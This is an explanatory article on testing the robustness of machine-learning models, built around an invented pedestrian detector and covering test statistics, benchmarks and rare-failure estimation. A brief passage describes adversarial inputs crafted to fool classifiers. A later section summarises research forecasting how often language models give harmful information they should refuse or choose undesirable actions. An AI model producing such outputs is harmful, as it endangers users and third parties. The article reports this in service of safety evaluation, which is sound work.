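# Evaluating the robustness of machine-learning models when test data cannot cover every operating condition

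## Robustness, operating conditions and disturbances

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a model to maintain its performance when conditions change. A model is a program that engineers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. For instance, they can fit one to many labelled photographs so that it picks out pedestrians. Such a model may work well on photographs like those examples but badly in rain, at night or behind a dirty lens, so its makers test it in changed conditions before they put it to use. They cannot test every condition, because weather, light, sensors and people all vary at once. Anyone evaluating robustness therefore has to use results from tested conditions to infer how the model will perform in untested ones.

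### From "any circumstances" to an operating domain

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (ISO, 2021) defined robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, no system meets this definition, and no test is needed to show it, since any camera-based pedestrian detector fails when its camera is covered. Testing also could not confirm that a system met the definition, because "any circumstances" includes conditions that nobody has thought of. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, uses the weaker wording "under a variety of circumstances". This definition is too easy to meet, because performing well on two sunny afternoons and a cloudy one would be enough.

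Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, distinguish "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". The first is the measure of performance that should stay stable, and the choice of measure depends on which errors do harm. A filter that selects safe videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it rejects many harmless ones, whereas a shop may put up with false alerts from a theft-detection system that catches most thieves. Testers of a pedestrian detector need to count false alarms as well as the share of pedestrians it finds, because a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere whenever it rained would keep that share high. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure an appropriate level of robustness, but Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act gives no metric or threshold for it.

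A usable definition also needs a tolerance. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call a model robust if input changes within a specified range do not push its performance below a permitted level. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, which describes the methods of the French research programme Confiance.ai, set a maximum deviation for a given intensity of disturbance. The resulting claim is much narrower than the one in ISO's definition, and a tester could show it to be false. For example, the claim might be that in rain of up to 50 mm per hour, the share of pedestrians the detector finds is at most three percentage points lower than in dry weather.

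A model's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. In the draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, ISO (2025) describes a domain as a set of bounded attributes, which may be numerical or categorical, and says that choosing them is often not straightforward. Each attribute, or parameter, is one property of the conditions, with a stated range.

Take an invented example. A town runs a small driverless shuttle at up to 20 km/h, and a camera-based model on board detects pedestrians. The makers describe the operating domain by six parameters (all values, like every later figure about the shuttle, are made up):

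| Parameter | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | daylight (over 1,000 lux); dusk or dawn (50–1,000 lux); night with street lighting (5–50 lux); night without (under 5 lux) |
| Precipitation | none; light rain (up to 2.5 mm/h); moderate rain (2.5–10 mm/h); heavy rain (10–50 mm/h) |
| Fog | none (visibility over 1,000 m); thin (200–1,000 m); dense (50–200 m) |
| Lens dirt | clean; up to 5% of the lens covered; 5–20% covered |
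| Distance to the pedestrian | up to 10 m; 10–20 m; 20–30 m; 30–40 m |
| Clothing contrast with the background | high; low |

A condition combination consists of one level for each parameter, for example a lit street at night, heavy rain, no fog, a clean lens, and a pedestrian in low-contrast clothing 35 m away. There are 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 1,152 such combinations. Even this list is coarse, because rain of 11 mm/h and rain of 49 mm/h fall into the same level, and the detector may work in one but not the other. The list excludes snow because the town withdraws the shuttle when it snows.

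A disturbance is a change in conditions or input that should not stop the model from doing its task. Nightfall, rain, fog and dirt on the lens are disturbances for the shuttle. Sensor noise would also be one, as would a typing error for a model that reads text. Distance and clothing are ordinary variation rather than disturbances, because pedestrians normally stand at various distances and wear various coats. ISO's draft makes a similar distinction between measuring performance separately for ordinary features of the data and testing the response to an unwanted condition. Both kinds of parameter still belong in the list, because fog that barely affects the image of a person 5 m away may completely hide a person 35 m away.

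Severity is the strength of a disturbance. Where possible, it should be measured in physical units, such as millimetres of rain per hour, metres of visibility or the share of the lens covered by dirt, so that a tester can compare the severity in the test with that on the street.

### Test sets, distribution shift and the edge of the domain

A test set is a collection of cases with known answers that developers keep out of training and use to estimate how often the finished model errs. Developers usually create one by shuffling the data they have collected and setting a part aside. If the shuttle's makers film from May to September and set aside every fifth image, neither the training images nor the test images will show November drizzle, and a score of 98% will measure performance only in summer conditions. Ben Braiek and Khomh treat good results on test data that match the training data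 as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A distribution shift is any difference between the data that developers trained or tested a model on and the data it processes in use.

Only some of these differences fall within the operating domain. ISO's draft gives examples for a speech-recognition system designed for German as spoken in Germany. Robustness inside the domain covers background speech, noise from a cheap microphone, damaged audio files, and rare material such as technical terms borrowed from English, which are part of the language but differ from most of it. Austrian German, which has its own words and pronunciation, is outside the domain. A developer may still test on it so that users know what to expect if they use the system in Austria, although Austrian German remains outside the intended domain. The tester can also include Swiss German, or every variety beyond the intended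 one.

Another example in the draft fits less well. Suppose half the intended speakers are men and half are women, but in actual use 80% are men. The draft classifies this as robustness outside the domain, although every speaker is within the stated domain and only the proportions differ. A hypothetical system that gets 95% of words right for men and 90% for women scores 92.5% on the balanced mixture and 94% on the new one, even though its performance on each group is unchanged. It is cleaner to reserve "outside the domain" for conditions beyond the stated ranges and to call a changed mixture a distribution shift within the domain. A tester who has separate scores for men and women can calculate the score for any mixture of the two by re-weighting, but cannot get the score for Austrian voices by re-weighting results for German ones.

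The criteria for acceptable behaviour can also change at the edge of the domain. ISO's draft allows for robustness through organisational measures, such as handing control to a human operator once the system detects an unusual condition. Although the shuttle's makers do not promise that the detector will find pedestrians in snow, they may well promise that the shuttle will recognise snow and stop. In that case, the test should measure how reliably it recognises snow.

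### Natural disturbances and chosen inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to cause an error, whereas fog and dirt arise without anyone intending to fool the detector. The alteration can be invisible, like the noise that Ben Braiek and Khomh mention, which makes a model classify harmless moles as malignant. It can also be a physical object, such as sunglasses worn to defeat face recognition. ISO's draft classifies adversarial robustness as part of robustness inside the domain. This makes some sense, because a photograph with a few imperceptibly altered pixels still shows a street in daylight.

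For measurement, though, the two need different mathematics. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write a popular version of adversarial robustness as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y) \sim D}(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, *D* the distribution of ordinary data and *f* the model; δ is a change added to the input, and *b* is a small limit on its size. The minimum makes this a worst case, in which the attacker searches for the change that does the most damage. Natural disturbances involve no search, but they are often large. Dense fog alters nearly every pixel of an image, a change far larger than any small *b*. Robustness to attacks therefore doesn't establish robustness to natural disturbances, or the reverse, although Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against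 adversarial inputs also helped considerably with common disturbances. Tamponi and colleagues contrast self-driving cars with forecasts of a virus's spread, where an epidemiologist may have little reason to worry about attackers. From here on, "disturbance" means a natural one.

### The performance drop and the average over disturbances

The simplest measure of robustness is the performance drop. The tester scores the model the same way in normal conditions and under the disturbance, then takes the difference. If the shuttle's detector finds 98% of pedestrians in dry daylight and 91% in heavy rain, the drop is seven percentage points. Ben Braiek and Khomh also give the ratio of the two scores, here 91/98, or about 0.93, where 1 would mean no loss. Both figures measure only the change in performance. A poor detector that falls from 80% to 78% has a smaller drop and a better ratio, but misses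 more than twice as many pedestrians in the rain. Testers therefore need to report both scores alongside the drop.

Unchanged output is also a separate property, because a model's output can stay the same across conditions and still be wrong. For example, a detector may miss the same pedestrian in both clear air and fog.

With many disturbances, researchers usually want one number. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined the corruption robustness of a classifier as

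$$E_{c \sim C}\,[\,P_{(x,y) \sim D}(f(c(x)) = y)\,]$$

*C* is a set of corruptions, their word for disturbances that degrade the input, and *c* is one of them. The inner term is the probability that the model gives the correct label after *c* has altered the input. The outer *E* averages this probability over the corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. To estimate it for images, they built ImageNet-C, which applies 15 algorithmic corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) still use the measure in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They report 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, a counterpart of ImageNet-C with small images, calculated as the unweighted mean accuracy over all the corruptions.

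That mean hides large differences between corruptions, as Hendrycks and Dietterich's own results show. They divided each network's errors under a corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, so that AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption and lower is better. VGG-11 averaged 93.5, a modest improvement, but it scored 75 on changed brightness and 107 on pixelated images, which is worse than AlexNet. Its average would therefore be a poor reason to choose it for a low-resolution camera.

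The same results also show why a good score under disturbance need not mean a small drop in accuracy. ResNet-50 made about 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), but averaged 76.7% as many under corruption. It was better everywhere, but its advantage shrank when the images got worse. After subtracting each network's clean error, Hendrycks and Dietterich found little change in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet and, if anything, a decline.

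The weights in the formula should be real-world frequencies, but Siedel and colleagues note that nobody can be certain how often corruptions occur. Weighting all corruptions equally, as is usual, is also a choice. In ImageNet-C, noise and blur make up seven of the 15 kinds of corruption. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticises that benchmark for over-representing some kinds of disturbance and omitting others. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) offers a way to check for over-representation. Two corruptions overlap if networks that withstand one tend to withstand the other, and a benchmark with several overlapping corruptions in effect counts the same ability more than once.

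Weighting each condition by its true frequency would not solve the problem either. Suppose the shuttle's detector finds 70% of pedestrians in heavy rain, which falls in 2% of operating hours, and 98% the rest of the time. The weighted average is 97.4%, yet the detector misses three in ten pedestrians in heavy rain. An average over single disturbances also doesn't show how the detector performs when rain and a dirty lens occur together. ISO's draft requires testers to measure each disturbance separately wherever possible and also to evaluate meaningful combinations.

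### Kinds of evidence and kinds of data

ISO's 2021 report divides methods of assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical. Statistical methods compute a score on a specified dataset and compare it with a target, so another team with the same data can reproduce the result. Formal methods, which have their own standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), prove mathematically that a property holds over a whole domain. A proof covers inputs that nobody tested, but Awadid and Robert warn that formal methods may be unworkable for complex models or where no formal specification exists. It is hard, for example, to define "a pedestrian in fog" as a mathematical set of images. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, as when engineers ride the shuttle in a field trial and assess its behaviour. Awadid and Robert use "empirical robustness" differently, for tests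 on deliberately altered datasets, which would mostly count as statistical in ISO's scheme. The ISO report treats the three kinds of method as partial indicators that an evaluator has to combine, and adds that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee performance.

Statistical evidence depends on where the data come from. For the shuttle in heavy rain, real data are recordings that its camera made in heavy rain. Processed data are real recordings, perhaps of a dry street, to which an algorithm has added streaks and blur. Simulated data are images that a program computes from a model of the street, the rain and the camera, without needing a recording of the scene. Generated data are images of a rainy street that a generative model produces after training on many other pictures.

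Every alternative to real recordings is easier to vary, but its rain is only an approximation. The Confiance.ai tools, for example, apply Gaussian blur to simulate camera vibration and delete columns of pixels to simulate a failing sensor. ImageNet-C generates fog with a random-texture algorithm, and its five severity levels are settings of that algorithm, not visibilities in metres. The shuttle's makers therefore cannot infer from a model's score at "severity 3" alone how it would perform in fog with 150 m of visibility.

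## What a finite number of tests can show about the failure rate

Real recordings are the most direct evidence about a model, but their number limits how low a failure rate they can demonstrate. The calculation is simplest in the best case, where the tester draws every test at random from the conditions in which the model will work, and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of the next. Real tests rarely meet both requirements, so testers usually need more of them to demonstrate the same failure rate.

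### Failure-free tests in the best case

Let each test be an image containing one pedestrian, and count a missed pedestrian as a failure. If the detector fails with probability *p*, its reliability is *R* = 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability *Rⁿ*. Now suppose the shuttle's makers want to claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If the claim is false, the detector passes *n* tests with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at the 299th test. In general, a tester who wants confidence *C* needs

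$$R^n = 1 - C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

tests without a failure, rounded up. At 95% confidence this gives 299 tests for a failure rate below 1% and 2,995 for one below 0.1%. For small *p* the result is close to 3/*p*, so a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

The 95% means that a detector with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this particular detector is good enough, which also depends on how plausible a good detector was before the test.

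A tester can allow for some failures by adding up the binomial probabilities of zero, one or two failures, but the test then has to be longer:

| Claim at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 tests | 46 | 61 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The tester has to choose a column of the table before starting. Suppose the makers plan 299 tests, see one failure, and extend the run to 473 because the table lists that number for one allowed failure. A detector with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-stage procedure 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is below 95%.

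The test also often rejects detectors that meet the requirement. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of processing 299 images without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 0.035%. Developers who want to demonstrate a failure rate below 1% therefore have to build a detector that is much better than that, or run a longer test that permits some failures.

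Because this test counts only misses, the makers also need a separate check on false alarms. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, do this for software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. They set the age threshold just high enough to catch every under-age person in the test set, then measure how many adults get through without a manual check. In their synthetic example with 1,500 under-age cases, the threshold was 25.1 years, and 76.6% of people aged 18 to 50 passed unchecked. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold after seeing the results can make the software look more reliable than it is. They also use the formula only as a rule of thumb, because it assumes the same probability of failure for every case, whereas a real age estimator is more likely to let through a 17-year-old than a 12-year-old.

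The formula still holds when some cases are harder than others, as long as the tester draws cases at random from actual use. Each draw then has the same overall chance, *p*, of being a failure. The test measures only this chance, which is an average over easy and hard cases.

### The cost of a separate claim for each condition

If heavy rain again makes up 2% of the shuttle's operating hours, a random sample of 299 images will contain about six from heavy rain. If the detector passes all six, the same formula shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate in heavy rain is below 39%.

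The makers need 299 failure-free images in each of the shuttle's 1,152 condition combinations, or 344,448 in total, to claim a failure rate below 1% in every combination. For a rate below 0.1%, they need 3,450,240. These totals are too small if the makers want to be 95% sure that all the claims are true together. If the detector's true failure rate were 1% in every combination, it would pass in about 58 of them by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of claims. For the 1% claim, this raises the requirement from 299 images per combination to 1,000, or 1,152,000 in total.

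The makers can reduce the number of tests needed by assuming that a model performs similarly under similar combinations of conditions, for example that a detector that works in light rain at both 10 m and 30 m also works at 20 m. The formula itself treats each combination separately, without using results from the others.

### Very low failure rates

A failure rate of 1% per image is very high by aviation standards. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) applied the same arithmetic to flight software whose permitted probability of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour mission. Such software would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114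 years.

Engineers can still face an impractically long wait if they correct each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the aviation target. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

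Testing faster than real time helps more, at least for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day in use, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. A detector can process stored images much faster than a shuttle can collect them. But the tester also has to establish the correct answer for each input, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the program.

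People usually have to label camera images by hand. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated the cost of showing directly that a car's perception software is safer than a human driver. They started with at least 250 million kilometres per fatal accident in Germany and one labelled image every ten metres, which gives 25 billion images. They multiplied this by three for statistical confidence, by ten because the public will probably expect machines to be safer than people, and by two because perception causes only part of the risk. Labelling the resulting 1.5 trillion images at about €0.78 each would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019. They chose several of these factors without firm evidence, and this is their most favourable estimate.

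Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why software becomes harder to improve as it gets more reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get corrected, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In one command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 time units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. The total testing time was 22 times the estimate at the 40th failure and 70 times the estimate at the 130th. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

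They also warn that a correction can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to be confident that it hasn't except to run the corrected program for a long time. The problem is at least as serious for a machine-learning model. When the shuttle's makers retrain the detector to fix its errors in fog, they change many of its internal parameters at once, so the tests it passed earlier in dry weather no longer count fully as evidence about the new version.

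*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the failure-free formula to driverless cars, counting each mile as one test. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

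This is a lower bound, because a real fleet will eventually have a fatal accident. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive for its fatality rate to be known to within 20%. If fatal events occur independently at a constant rate, the relative uncertainty after *x* of them is roughly 1.96/√*x*. An uncertainty of 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer fleet would need even longer, because it would have fewer deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the corresponding failure-free test for injuries would take only a few million miles.

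### What driverless fleets have since shown

Driverless fleets have now driven enough miles to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million Waymo miles with human benchmarks and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A peer-reviewed follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles,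 in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for the general driving population.

Waymo reports 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or worse per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. Outsiders can check such rates only in part. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, notes that US companies must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

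Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers at these distances. Waymo's total reached 200 million miles in February 2026, less than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to support such a comparison. At the human death rate they used, a fleet would average about 2.2 deaths in 200 million miles, but would still have an 11% chance of having none.

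The injury results are good evidence that the RAND calculation underestimated how much could eventually be learned from fleets, at least about outcomes frequent enough to count. They do not help a company decide whether to put a vehicle on the road, because it can collect them only by exposing the public to a vehicle whose failure rate is still unknown. They also describe particular software versions in particular cities. If Waymo entered a snowy city or replaced its perception software, the earlier miles would still be relevant evidence, but they would not be a random sample from the new conditions of use. Finally, crash counts measure the performance of the whole vehicle. Other sensors, cautious driving and the reactions of other road users can prevent a crash after a camera-based detector has missed somebody, so a low crash rate does not establish a low failure rate for the detector.

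### Correlated tests

Consecutive camera images are nearly identical. At 20 images per second, the shuttle's camera takes 299 images of the same pedestrian in 15 seconds. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the first image, it will probably do so in the rest, so the makers learn little more than they would from one test. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that images taken less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres. These distances are a guess about driving scenes, and a dirty lens would keep images correlated over much longer distances.

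Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model to show what correlation does to the bound. Let *x* be the probability that any given test is a failure, and λ the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The system then passes *n* tests in a row with probability

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

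If λ = *x*, a failure does not make another more likely on the next test, and the expression reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ as before. Suppose the shuttle's detector fails on 1% of images and λ is 0.9, so its failures come in runs of ten on average. It then has a 73% chance of passing 299 consecutive images, compared with 5% if the tests were independent. The makers would need nearly 3,000 images to bring that chance down to 5%.

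In the extreme case λ = 1, every test has the same result, and the probability of passing them all is 1 − *x*, however many there are. As Salako and Zhao note, a system that fails more than once in 10,000 demands could then pass every test with a probability of up to 0.9999. To make the tests less dependent on each other, testers can count encounters instead of images, for example by counting all the images of one pedestrian on one walk as a single test. The results of encounters on the same afternoon may still be correlated, because they share the weather and the state of the lens.

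Correlation also undermines a popular way to reduce testing. Suppose the shuttle had two detectors and stopped whenever either one saw a pedestrian. If each missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would miss one in a million. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, the makers could then support the one-in-a-million claim with about 3,700 failure-free tests of each detector, instead of three million tests of the pair.

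But Gottschalk and colleagues found that neural networks trained for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs. In experiments with small academic image sets, errors had a correlation of about 0.60 even between networks with different training data, architectures and starting values. With that correlation, the two detectors would both miss about six pedestrians in 10,000, which is 600 times the rate calculated for independent errors. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but in these preliminary experiments it also made the individual networks worse. Errors were less correlated between networks that used different simulated sensors, but still not independent. Butler and Finelli had already criticised the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in conventional software.

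### The wrong mixture of conditions

The bound a test gives on the failure rate applies to the mixture of conditions that the tester sampled. Littlewood and Strigini likewise say that test cases for ordinary software must be statistically representative of the inputs it receives in use, and that the same program can be much less reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is and convert a reliability figure from one site to another.

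Re-weighting can correct the mixture only for conditions that the shuttle's makers have tested. Suppose they have no images from heavy rain, which makes up 2% of use, but have shown a failure rate below 1% in all other conditions. In the worst case, the detector misses everybody in heavy rain. The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%, and more tests in dry weather could not bring the upper limit below 2%.

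A test mixture can also be too hard. Testers often include disproportionately many difficult cases to find faults. These cases help them improve the detector, but the failure rate in such a test may be much higher than in ordinary use, so it does not estimate the rate that passengers and pedestrians will experience.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference includes what the makers knew before the test, which the failure-free formula leaves out. It expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates the prior with the test results. This gives a direct statement such as "the probability that the failure rate is below 1% is 95%". However, a full prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and hardly anyone has enough evidence for that.

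Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews a version in which the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious target ε. The assessor wants to show that the failure rate is no higher than a less ambitious limit *b*. Many priors are consistent with the stated θ, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence that the failure rate is within *b*.

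For failure-free tests, that prior puts the whole probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *b*. A system at ε is the worst of the good ones and so the least likely of them to pass. A system just above *b* is the best of the unacceptable ones and so the most likely of those to pass. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

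Suppose ε = 0.1% and *b* = 1% for the shuttle. If the makers can justify a 90% prior probability that the detector meets the 0.1% target, they need 83 failure-free tests to reach 95% confidence in the 1% limit. They need 204 if the prior probability is 75%, and 326 if it is 50%. The last figure is higher than the 299 from the ordinary formula, although the two kinds of confidence do not mean quite the same thing. The number of tests required can therefore depend heavily on the prior, and an overconfident prior leads to too few tests.

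*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists evidence that could justify a prior: long successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process, including the team's expertise. Not all of this applies to a learned model. Checking the code of the shuttle's detector would establish that it performs its calculations correctly, but would provide little evidence that it can find pedestrians in fog. The record of an earlier version in another town would be better evidence, if the makers can show that the towns are similar. Results on processed images might also help justify the prior, once someone has shown how well they predict results on real images. The makers can't also use the 299 test images for the prior, because this would count the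 same evidence twice.

Salako and Zhao extend the method to assessors who suspect that the tests may be correlated. If the assessor gives any probability to positive correlation and rules out a perfect system, confidence first rises with each failure-free test and then falls towards zero, because even good systems eventually fail. A detector that just meets the 0.1% target has about a 74% chance of passing 299 independent tests, but less than one chance in 20,000 of passing 10,000. If it does pass 10,000, the assessor has to consider other explanations, such as test images that are all easy or a scoring program that fails to record misses. Either would let a bad detector pass every test too.

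Confidence does not decline in this way for a reactor protection system simple enough to be free of faults, because the absence of faults would explain any number of passes. Salako and Zhao do not expect driverless cars to be free of faults, because the cars' software relies on imperfect machine learning. In their driverless-car example, a few failures during a long test eventually allow more confidence than none, because the failures show that the tests can detect them. Their worst case is deliberately extreme, and an assessor can make it less likely with evidence. For example, the shuttle's makers could plant images that the detector is known to get wrong and check that the scoring program reports them.

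### Splitting a rare failure into steps

When simple random tests would take too long, a tester may be able to use more information from each one. Each test gives a pass or a fail, but most models also produce a score that shows how close they came to failing. For example, a pedestrian detector that finds someone with a score just above its threshold came close to missing that person.

Multilevel splitting uses near misses to estimate very small probabilities. Webb and colleagues (2019), and later Tit and colleagues, applied it to neural networks that classify images. Suppose the makers want to know how often random sensor noise causes the detector to miss the pedestrian in one particular image, and the true rate is one in a million noise patterns. With simple random sampling, they would need to test about ten million patterns to see ten failures.

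With splitting, they begin with 1,000 random patterns and rank them by how close each comes to causing a miss. They keep the worst 100, and the score of the mildest pattern in that group becomes the first level, which a random pattern reaches with a probability of about one in ten. Next they copy the 100 survivors to get back to 1,000 and change each copy in many small random steps. They choose the steps so that the patterns keep their original relative probabilities, and they reject any step that falls back below the level. The result is an approximate random sample of noise patterns that are at least that harmful. They again keep the worst tenth, set a new level, and continue until a tenth of the patterns cause a miss. If *L*₁ to *L*₆ are the levels, with *L*₆ the point of failure, and *s* measures how harmful a pattern is, then

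$$P(s \ge L_6) = P(s \ge L_1)\,P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1)\cdots P(s \ge L_6 \mid s \ge L_5) \approx 0.1^6$$

Six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, multiply to a probability of one in a million. With 20 small changes per replaced pattern, the procedure runs the detector roughly 90,000 times instead of ten million.

To use the method, the makers must know the probability distribution of the disturbance and be able to sample from it. This is realistic for electronic noise that they have measured in the laboratory. Nobody has such a distribution for everything that rain does to a street scene, and if the assumed distribution is wrong, the result is a precise estimate for the wrong noise. The score must also worsen gradually as the detector approaches failure. If a few isolated noise patterns cause a miss but similar patterns do not come close to causing one, the procedure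 can fail to find them. Each estimate applies to only one image, so the makers must repeat the procedure on others to assess the detector as a whole.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study language models with a different kind of graded score, and they need no formula for the distribution of inputs. A developer may test a model on a few hundred or a few thousand queries before users send it billions, so behaviour that never occurs in the test can still occur in use.

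A model's answer to a fixed query varies from one attempt to the next. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate, for each query, the probability *q* that the answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but some are larger than others, and the risk in a large deployment comes mainly from the largest. To forecast them, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score ψ = −ln(−ln *q*). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for high scores

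$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where *a* and *b* are constants. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose one query in 100 has a *q* of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a *q* of at least 1%. When the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln *q* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line holds, −ln *q* falls by another third for each further factor of ten. A developer who has tested only 1,000 queries would then predict a *q* of about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

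Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating large sets of queries, forecasting from a small part and comparing the forecast with the rest. In experiments on harmful information that the models should refuse to give, they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all combinations of test size and deployment size, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line fitted to the worst cases.

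In other experiments, the models answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was an undesirable action. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for a safety decision when the predicted risk is far below the limit, but much less useful when the risk is close to it. The fit depends on only ten values, so a different sample of test queries can change it noticeably. The experiments covered deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from thousands of queries to billions would extrapolate the fit much further than anyone has checked.

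The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, and they note that hostile users may adapt their queries to the model. The makers of the shuttle could similarly extrapolate from their detector's lowest scores for real pedestrians to even lower ones. But if all their images date from May to September, they would be forecasting the worst cases in a longer series of summer images, and would have no estimate for November.

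## Untested combinations of conditions and how to measure coverage

Testing a model on more images from the same conditions makes the estimate of its performance in those conditions more precise, but provides no evidence about other conditions. For example, two detectors could both find every pedestrian in a million dry-weather images even though only one works in fog, and testing them on another million dry-weather images would not reveal which one.

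### Equal test scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Developers who select only on performance on that data choose among these models more or less arbitrarily, and the one they pick may not work under other conditions.

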